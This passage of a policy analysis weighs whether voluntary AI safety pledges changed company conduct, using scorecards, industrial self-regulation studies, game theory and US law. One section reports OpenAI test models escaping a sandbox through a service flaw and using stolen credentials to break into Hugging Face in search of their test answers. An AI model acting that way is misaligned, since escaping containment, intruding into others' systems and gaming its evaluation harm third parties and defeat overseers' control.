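Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge had any effect, since a company might already have been doing what it promised, as OpenAI was with red-teaming. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, at the end of 2024, so they have no earlier scores for comparison.

Wang and colleagues found that early signatories scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed that September. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited the commitments better. Two extra months under the pledge can hardly have improved companies enough to explain a gap of 24 points.

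Inflection was one of the first seven companies to sign, yet it scored only 37 per cent, below the average of the September group. The other six early signatories averaged 74 per cent. All six are large developers or leading AI laboratories, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association. Without them, the early signatories would have no advantage over the September group. Membership of the Forum may have helped, since it publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, but these companies also have the most staff to write safety documents.

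To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need scores from before and after it, for companies that signed and for similar companies that did not. Suppose they check whether ten companies of each kind publish the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Published before the pledge | Published after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten signatories | 4 | 8 | +4 |
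| Ten similar companies that did not sign | 2 | 5 | +3 |

A scorecard compiled afterwards would show 80 per cent of signatories publishing, against 50 per cent of the others, and a careless reader might credit the pledge with the 30-point gap. Someone who looked only at the signatories would see a rise of 40 points. But the other companies improved by 30 points without signing anything, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for test results. The better estimate of the pledge's effect is

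(8 − 4) − (5 − 2) = 1 company in ten,

or 10 points. With groups this small, one company could easily change its practice for reasons that have nothing to do with the pledge.

This method assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the pledge. The estimate is too high if the signatories were already improving faster. It is too low if the other companies copied the signatories, because the pledge would then have changed both groups.

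Researchers could attempt a real version of this comparison by applying the same 30 indicators to archived web pages from June 2023. Finding non-signatories to compare would be difficult, because most of the leading American developers signed, and xAI and Mistral, two obvious candidates that did not, were only months old at the time. The scoring would also have to be more consistent, since two careful readers disagree on a quarter of the judgements, which could hide a real change of 10 points.

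### How many companies published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 offer better evidence because one of the promises had a deadline. According to the UK government's text, signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. By then, 20 organisations had signed.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that the evaluator keeps of these documents, shows how many had published one by about March 2025.

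| Status about a month after the deadline | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

That is 60 per cent. A stricter count would leave out xAI, whose document was still a draft, and give 55 per cent. A more lenient one would include IBM's summary of its existing practices and Samsung's framework for AI on its own devices, and give 70 per cent.

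In this case, we can compare what companies did before and after the pledge. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, and Google DeepMind had done so only days earlier. The other nine followed within about ten months. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Six companies in three countries are unlikely to have published in the same month by coincidence. Some might have written a framework eventually without the pledge, but it very probably determined when they published.

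The effect seems to have faded after the deadline. When SaferAI's researchers graded the frameworks later in 2025, there were still 12, with six missing. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published one in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline. SaferAI's median grade of 18 per cent also suggests that a published framework may contain little. The Seoul pledge was effective at getting companies to publish documents by the deadline, which was the part of the pledge that outsiders could most easily check.

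### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than whether companies keep their promises. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since 2024. The July 2026 edition, the fourth, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing.

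The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and they could choose how to weigh the indicators within each area. Using the American scale, where an A is 4 points and an F is 0, the institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the six area scores to get an overall score.

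| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Signed 2023 White House commitments | Signed Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | Yes, as Google | Yes, as Google |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | No | Yes |
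| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | No | Yes |

All four companies that signed the White House commitments scored higher than all five that did not, with an average of 2.07 against 0.64. But the Seoul results are a reason for caution about crediting the signatures. Among the five lowest-scoring companies, the three that signed the Seoul pledge (Z.ai, xAI and Mistral) average 0.62, while the two that did not (Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) average 0.67. Five companies are far too few to show that the Seoul pledge had no effect, but a company can clearly sign it and still score badly.

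The two scorecards rank the companies they share in almost the same order. OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places, in opposite order, followed by Google and Meta. But the scores are very different, and both can be right because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83 per cent for keeping a loosely worded set of promises, while the Index's experts gave it a C for how safe its practices were in absolute terms. No company got better than a D+ from the Index for existential safety, which the 2023 promises hardly mention.

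One of the Index's 37 indicators records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could have good safety practices and disagree with the campaign, so this indicator measures something closer to political agreement. However, it is too small a part of the Index to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

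Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. The July edition added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, and one reviewer was new. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey. Its fall from a D to an F may therefore reflect worse conduct, harder questions, less information or a combination of these. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often cannot distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. It does not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, the promise on which Wang and colleagues found the lowest scores, because companies disclose so little about it.

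#### When the promise itself changes

The Future of Life Institute's most important finding for voluntary commitments is that four companies near the top of its Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said that companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than the companies' published policies, which still call for safeguards, but he is right that the conditions for stopping have become looser. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

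A retreat like this might improve a company's score on a scorecard that compares its conduct only with its current policy, because a company that promises less has fewer promises to break. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the White House text, which no signatory can rewrite. The Index partly avoids it by grading the quality of each policy. For a company's own safety framework, a fair test would involve keeping every old version and recording both whether the company followed the version in force and whether it had removed a promise shortly before that promise became inconvenient.

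The Index also shows that a published framework may have little effect on release decisions. xAI has a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. OpenAI's leadership could overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. A company could therefore run every test it promised even if nobody below its top leadership could act on the results.

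### Safety reports that came late or not at all

A scorecard compiled once or twice a year can miss cases where a developer releases a model before its safety report. Developers usually publish this report, called a model card or system card, when they release an important model, so people can read about the tests before they come to depend on the product. In 2025 three large developers released models without one.

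Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model. It told TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety, but considered the release experimental and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Within days, Google had offered the experimental version to everyone who used its free Gemini app. The label made little difference to users, because the model could do the same things with or without it. A short model card appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. The White House commitments make no exception for experimental releases, but they also set no deadline for reports, so Google could argue that it was not late under their terms.

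OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate one. Whether this broke OpenAI's promise to the White House depends on the word "currently" in the July 2023 text, which covers models more powerful than any "currently released", including GPT-4. If "currently" refers to July 2023, GPT-4.1 was well above the threshold, and OpenAI had promised a public report on it. If the threshold rises with each new release, GPT-4.1 fell below it, because OpenAI already sold stronger reasoning models. The second reading is perhaps more natural, and it makes sense to spend the most effort on the most capable models. But it also lets a company release a widely used model without publishing any safety tests, as long as it already sells a more capable one.

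xAI did not sign the White House commitments, but it had promised in its own draft framework to share test results. The draft also said that a revised version would follow within three months. That date passed in May 2025, and the revision did not appear until August. In between, on 9 July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had in fact tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in late August, some six weeks after the launch. The tests may well have been sound, but until then outsiders had only an adviser's word for it.

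## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

Researchers have no scores for AI companies from before the pledges, so they can't measure how much the pledges changed the companies' behaviour. They can run a better test on chemical plants and other factories, which have reported their yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. The EPA publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory, and researchers can use them to compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with companies that did not.

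The effects of voluntary programmes are hard to measure, mainly because companies choose whether to join. A useless programme will look effective if cleaner companies are more likely to join, and a useful one may look like a failure if dirtier companies are. How far to trust each study below depends largely on how it dealt with this problem.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the US chemical industry's main trade association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical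 company from another. Everyone else blamed the whole industry, so a careful company could do little alone to protect its reputation.

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what companies had to do but set no results to achieve. For example, companies had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", with no amount specified. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

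Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

### Adverse selection and free-riding

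A voluntary programme can attract companies with bad records, because they have the most to gain from the reputation that membership brings, especially if outsiders cannot tell which members deserve it. Economists call this adverse selection. Once a company has joined and the pressure on it has eased, it may also do less than it promised.

Free-riding means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. Suppose ten chemical companies share a poor reputation. Cleaning up one plant costs its owner $5 million, and the improvement in the industry's reputation is worth $1 million to each company. Together the companies gain $10 million, but the owner gets only $1 million of that and so loses $4 million. If every owner makes the same calculation, nobody cleans up, unless one company is so large that its own gain would exceed $5 million. King and Lenox suggest that DuPont was in roughly this position.

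Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, likewise argues that the harm from a failure often falls on the whole industry rather than on the company responsible. There is some evidence that companies outside Responsible Care did benefit from it without joining. Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020), in their review of management research, *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies*, cite a study of share prices after chemical accidents. It found that the programme reduced the damage to other companies in the industry, including those that had never joined.

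Some scholars expected Responsible Care to work anyway. Executives might be ashamed to report slow progress to their peers, staff might come to share the codes' values, and companies could learn from each other how to cut waste cheaply. King and Lenox tested these reasonable expectations against the concern that companies would free-ride.

### What the emissions figures showed

One study covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

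King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. They used the EPA's thresholds for reporting accidental spills, which range from one pound for highly toxic substances such as arsenic to 5,000 pounds for less toxic ones such as isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, then measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

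Dirtier companies turned out to be more likely to join, as adverse selection predicts. So were larger and better-known ones, which had more to lose from the industry's bad name. (Aragón-Correa and colleagues list this paper among those in which companies with good environmental records join, but it found the opposite.)

Members then improved more slowly than non-members, after allowing for size, starting level of pollution and other differences. The gap was small, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes any lasting differences between companies that join and those that do not. The gap was no longer statistically significant in this comparison, which could draw only on the few companies whose membership changed after 1990. The study therefore gives only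 weak evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, and it found no sign that the programme sped it up.

King and Lenox also compared real companies using the same subtraction as the previous section's invented table of signatories. Before 1990, future members and other companies were cutting their emissions at about the same pace. Afterwards, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. They ran this comparison in four ways, by company and by plant, and members fell behind by 7 to 11 points each time.

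The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

The members' poor showing has other possible explanations. They may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members and so looked dirtier by comparison. Responsible Care may also have led non-members to improve, for example by drawing campaigners' attention to companies outside the programme. That benefit would make the programme look less effective when the two groups were compared. Most of the variation in companies' progress remained unexplained, partly because a plant's emissions can stay level for years and then drop when it installs new equipment. King and Lenox did not measure other things the codes covered, such as worker safety.

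The association later changed the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King wrote that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme fulfil its promise. The poor results therefore come from the early version, in which companies assessed themselves.

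### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA launched its 33/50 programme, which it used to ask participants to cut their releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, the agency chose chemicals that were highly toxic, produced in large volumes and realistic for companies to reduce. Companies could choose which of the 17 to cut and how, and their legal duties stayed the same.

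The programme is hard to judge because its baseline year was three years before it began. Suppose releases had been falling by 10 per cent a year since 1988 for unrelated reasons. They would have been 27 per cent below the baseline by the time the programme began, 34 per cent below it by 1992 and 52 per cent below it by 1995, so companies would have met both targets even if the programme had done nothing.

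Comparing participants with non-participants removes any trend that affected both. Early studies that did this had mixed results. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* attributed this partly to their treating a whole company as taking part or not, when a company could enrol only some of its plants. When the new study classified each plant separately, it found that participating plants had cut their releases of the 17 chemicals significantly faster than other plants between 1988 and 1995. The effect was smaller when the study classified whole companies instead.

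For example, suppose a company has ten plants of equal size. Four take part in a programme and cut their releases by 50 per cent, while the other six cut theirs by 30 per cent, the same as plants elsewhere. The programme made a difference of 20 percentage points at the four plants. But the company's average cut is 38 per cent, so a study that counts all ten plants as participants would find a difference of only 8 points, which researchers could easily mistake for chance.

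Even when a study classifies plants correctly, companies' choices about which plants to enrol can still bias its results. A company that already planned to replace a solvent at one factory had good reason to enrol that factory and take the credit. The evidence for 33/50 is still clearly better than the evidence for Responsible Care, and Aragón-Correa and colleagues single it out as a programme that appears to have been effective, while most US schemes disappointed.

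The same distinction could matter for AI. A company signs a pledge as a whole, but may apply it to its flagship model and not to the smaller models it sells to other businesses. A scorecard that gives the company a single grade would not show this difference.

### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Outside certifiers check whether a site has the procedures that the standard requires, such as setting goals and reviewing progress, but they do not certify that it pollutes less than other sites. A site usually hires its own certifier, as polluting plants in Gujarat hired their auditors. More than 300,000 organisations in 171 countries had adopted the standard by 2018.

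In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash chose the standard because its monitoring and penalties were weak but not absent. They studied more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution, and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Because facilities that join may differ from those that don't, Potoski and Prakash adjusted for each facility's past emissions and its record of obeying the law. They also allowed for unmeasured factors, such as a conscientious manager, that might lead a facility both to join and to pollute less. The result held, but these corrections depend on assumptions about why facilities join, which a study that assigned certification at random would not need.

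In a companion article the same year, Potoski and Prakash studied nearly 3,700 facilities and found that certified ones complied with the law better than they would have without joining. According to Aragón-Correa and colleagues, a later study of 3,700 facilities by the same pair found no improvement beyond what the law required. Both findings can be true if certification helped facilities obey the law more often but not go further than it.

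Other research has been less encouraging. In most of the studies that Aragón-Correa and colleagues reviewed, certified facilities had emissions similar to or worse than those of uncertified ones. They suggest that organisers have little reason to exclude poor performers when a standard depends on having many members. Differences between countries may explain some of the disagreement. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that how well ISO 14001 works depends on how strict a country's regulations are, so a result from American plants under the Clean Air Act may not hold elsewhere.

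### When companies police themselves in earnest

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also encourages companies to look for their own violations, and can reduce the penalties for those that find, report and correct them. A company's promise to look for violations might lead to real changes, or it might be meant only to please the regulator.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when promises to self-regulate led to better compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties.

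These two results are more compatible than they first appear. Frequent inspections make it hard for a company to keep up a false impression, and they reassure honest companies that their rivals are not cheating. A company that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. But companies that volunteer without a threat may have been more willing from the start, in which case the lack of a threat would indicate their good intentions rather than cause them.

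Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Together with King and Lenox's findings, this suggests that a programme with no entry requirements may attract the companies least likely to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

### What the better programmes had in common

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to regulate themselves. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute assessed its members' plants, and twice it passed an assessment to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In one of those cases the commission ordered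 a shutdown.

| Programme | Who checked | Penalty | Measurable target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | The companies themselves | Expulsion, never used | None | Members improved no faster than others |
| 33/50, 1991–95 | Anyone could read the yearly release figures | None | Cuts of 33 and 50 per cent | Participating plants cut releases faster |
| ISO 14001 | Outside certifiers | Weak | None for emissions | Faster cuts in a large US study, mixed results elsewhere |
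| Nuclear institute | The institute's own assessors | Referral to a regulator that could close the plant | Safety assessments of each plant | Successful, in Rees's judgement |

King wrote in the Tuck article that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. The table broadly supports him, but 33/50 fits less well because it had no penalties or auditors. It did have a short list of chemicals and a numerical target with a deadline, and the law required companies to report their releases. Members of Responsible Care filed the same reports, so publishing the data was not enough. The difference may be that anyone could compare a 33/50 participant's figures with a specific promise. Similarly, the most successful part of the Seoul pledge was a deadline for publishing a document.

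Four programmes are too few to show which feature matters most, especially as they differed in many other ways. The wider literature has stronger evidence that a regulator is needed. Aragón-Correa and colleagues found that mandatory rules usually improved companies' environmental performance strongly, while voluntary programmes alone were unlikely to improve it significantly. The few studies that looked at both together found positive results.

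Apparently, the regulator does not have to be very strict. Economists quoted by the reviewers put the EPA's median fine for a violation in 2008 at only $2,300. But the fine understates what a company risks, because inspectors can also require repairs, and a known violation can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity.

The review also suggests caution about companies that join early. In a voluntary greenhouse gas programme, early joiners cut their emissions more than non-participants, but their cuts appeared to continue a trend they were already on. Late joiners seemed to care mainly about looking respectable. The White House scorecard shows a similar pattern.

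### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI companies share some of the chemical industry's reasons for making promises. Nash found that US trade associations' environmental codes arose in industries that the public and the government saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. A disaster caused by one AI company would probably damage the others' reputations too, so all have an interest in safety, but each is tempted to let the others pay for it. Like the early Responsible Care codes, the 2023 White House commitments mostly list activities without stating the intended results.

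King and Lenox compared about 1,500 companies, while only a few dozen develop frontier models. The small number makes a pledge's effect harder to measure, but it may make the pledge easier to enforce, since a small group can watch its members more closely. The nuclear institute also had few members.

Measurement is a more serious problem. Pollution comes out of a chimney or a drain, where an inspector can test it, and researchers can add it up in pounds, though they have to decide how to weight different poisons. King and Lenox's weights agreed only loosely with other official and academic ones, but their findings did not change when they tried an alternative. There is no comparable unit for the danger of an AI model. An outsider can't inspect a model that a company uses only internally, and two experts with full access may disagree about how dangerous it is. King and Lenox, who had data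 that companies were required by law to report, wrote that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries.

The worst dangers from AI are also rare events, so even if a programme made them less likely, it would take a long time to detect the improvement. Suppose that each of sixteen companies has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a pledge halves it. Over five years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 45 per cent without the pledge and 67 per cent with it. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the pledge had worked. King and Lenox left chemical accidents out of their measure for a similar reason.

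Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, such as AI agents getting out of test environments. But a company that monitors its agents carefully will find more of these incidents, so it could appear more dangerous than a company that doesn't. Chemical companies that reported their emissions fully and honestly may have had the same disadvantage.

The comparison works best for promises whose results outsiders can see, especially labelling. Google owns a video generator and YouTube, so it could promise that YouTube would label 90 per cent of videos from Google's generator by a fixed date. Journalists could test this by uploading a few hundred videos, as Indicator has already done, and run the same test on platforms that hadn't made the promise.

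## Competition, reputation and law: why a company keeps or breaks a promise

Every chemical company could save money by leaving the clean-up to others. AI companies have an even stronger incentive to leave safety work to others, because a company that delays a model for safety tests can lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B have each promised to finish three months of safety tests before releasing a new model. Each can wait for the results or release early, and neither knows what the other will do. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars.

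| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 60, B 60 | A 20, B 80 |
| A releases early | A 80, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

If B waits, A earns 60 by waiting too, or 80 by releasing early and winning customers before B arrives. If B releases early, A earns 20 by waiting or 40 by releasing early. A gains 20 by breaking its promise whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both release early and earn 40 each, though keeping their promises would have earned them 60 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both chief executives could sincerely want everyone to finish the tests and still release early. The table leaves out any harm that an untested model does to other people.

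A fine changes the result only if a company expects to lose more than the 20 it gains by releasing early. A fine of $1 million, the most that California can impose for one breach of a company's own safety framework, would leave A with 79 instead of 80 when B waits, so A would still release early. If the fine is $100 million and the chance of paying it is 30 per cent, the expected cost is 0.3 × 100 = 30. A then earns 50 by releasing early and 60 by waiting if B waits, or 10 by releasing early and 20 by waiting if B releases early. A is better off waiting in both cases. But if the chance of paying drops to 10 per cent, the expected cost is 10, and both companies go back to releasing early.

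Customers can have the same effect as a fine. Suppose that some hospitals and banks buy only from companies that have finished their tests, and that this business brings in $50 million in profit, which the two companies split equally if both qualify. If both wait, each earns 60 + 25 = $85 million, more than the $80 million it would earn by releasing early. If only A waits, it earns 20 + 50 = $70 million, more than the $40 million it would earn by also releasing early. If the business is worth only $30 million, a company does best by waiting if its rival releases early (50 against 40) and by releasing early if its rival waits (80 against 75), so one may end up serving the careful customers while the other releases early. In either case, customers have to know which companies really finished the tests, and they can't learn that from a press release.

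A company can also promise to wait for as long as its rival does. This changes nothing if there is only one launch, because each company can take the extra 20 before the other reacts. But if the companies expect to launch more models, and neither will ever wait again after one early release, the company that breaks its promise gains 20 once and then loses 20 (60 − 40) on every later launch. If there is an 80 per cent chance after each launch that another will follow, it can expect 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4 more launches, so it would lose 80 on them by breaking its promise. If the chance is 30 per cent, it can expect only about 0.4 more launches and would lose about 9, which is less than the 20 it gains, so it releases early.

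Conditional promises are therefore least reliable when a company thinks the next model could decide the race, which may also be when the danger is greatest. They also require each company to see what the others are doing, and much of the work happens in private. Anthropic's current policy has both problems, because part of its promise to halt depends on its rivals.

Nobody outside the companies knows what they really gain or lose by keeping or breaking a promise, but there are signs of pressure to release products quickly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the 2023 pledge, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. But Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a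 delay in November 2026, so waiting may sometimes do less harm than companies fear.

### Who can act on a broken promise

No one is assigned to enforce a voluntary commitment, but several people outside the company's management may be able to act if the company breaks it.

| Source of pressure | Who can act | What they must show | Use against frontier AI companies by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
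| State consumer protection law | The state's attorney general | A false or misleading public claim | California and Florida have sued OpenAI |
| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | That a large developer broke its own framework or made false statements about it | No known case |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state's attorney general and financial regulator | Much the same | Not in force until 1 January 2027 |
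| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A breach of the Act | The Commission reportedly plans two investigations |
| Securities law | Shareholders and the federal regulator | A false statement that would matter to an investor | No known case about a safety promise |
| A customer's contract | The customer | A breach of a written term and, for damages, a loss | No known case about a safety promise |
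| Protection for whistleblowers | The employee | A reasonable belief in a danger or a violation, and retaliation | No known case under SB 53 |

### Deception law and the Hugging Face case

US law forbids businesses to deceive the public, even in claims they had no duty to make. An attorney general usually has to show that a claim was likely to mislead ordinary people about something that mattered to them, but often doesn't have to prove that the company intended to. Promises about the future are harder to challenge than statements of fact. A company that says "we will pause if the danger becomes too great" and later changes its mind may have been honest when it said so, whereas "we test every model in a sealed environment" is false if the company doesn't do it.

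The Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar federal ban. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of racial and gender bias. That case concerned a finished product with a measurable error rate. It is harder to apply the ban to claims about how a company develops its most advanced models, and the first large test of this kind came after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

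OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. It kept the models in a sandbox, a test environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in that service, then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems because they had reasoned that the answers to their test might be there. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

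A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama and California later sent subpoenas, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

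*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident. But Bonta complained that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

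The case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading statements, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. The unfair competition claim will depend largely on how definite OpenAI's assurances were. The nuisance law would apply even if OpenAI had said nothing about safety, so a victory on nuisance alone would show little about whether courts will hold AI companies to their promises.

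In a case about ChatGPT filed in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of "falsely assuring users it was safe" and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. According to PPC Land, the statements at issue include a line on OpenAI's website calling safety "core to our mission" and an advertisement promising parents "always-on teen safety protections". The advertisement looks easier to challenge, because a court can check whether the protections were always on, while courts often treat statements like the one on the website as mere self-praise.

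Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to Open Class Actions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, and "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. Boone reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. None of these suits has yet produced a ruling that a frontier developer's safety promise was deceptive, so the size of the legal threat is unknown.

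### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

A company can avoid deception law by promising nothing. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly closes this gap by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the attorney general can sue. The same fine applies to false statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

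SB 53 turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty, but left companies to write most of their frameworks' content. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework. For example, in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high hacking risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disagreed, saying the extra safeguards applied only when a model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Bonta's office has not publicly brought a case over the dispute.

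SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Hugging Face break-in did not qualify because, according to KQED, the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Developers report even qualifying incidents to a state emergency office, not to the public. The break-in, the best-known AI safety failure of the year, led to a lawsuit under two much older laws, and SB 53 played no visible part. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his stricter first bill.

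New York's RAISE Act is similar but will not take effect until 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says it will require large developers to publish frameworks and adhere to them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

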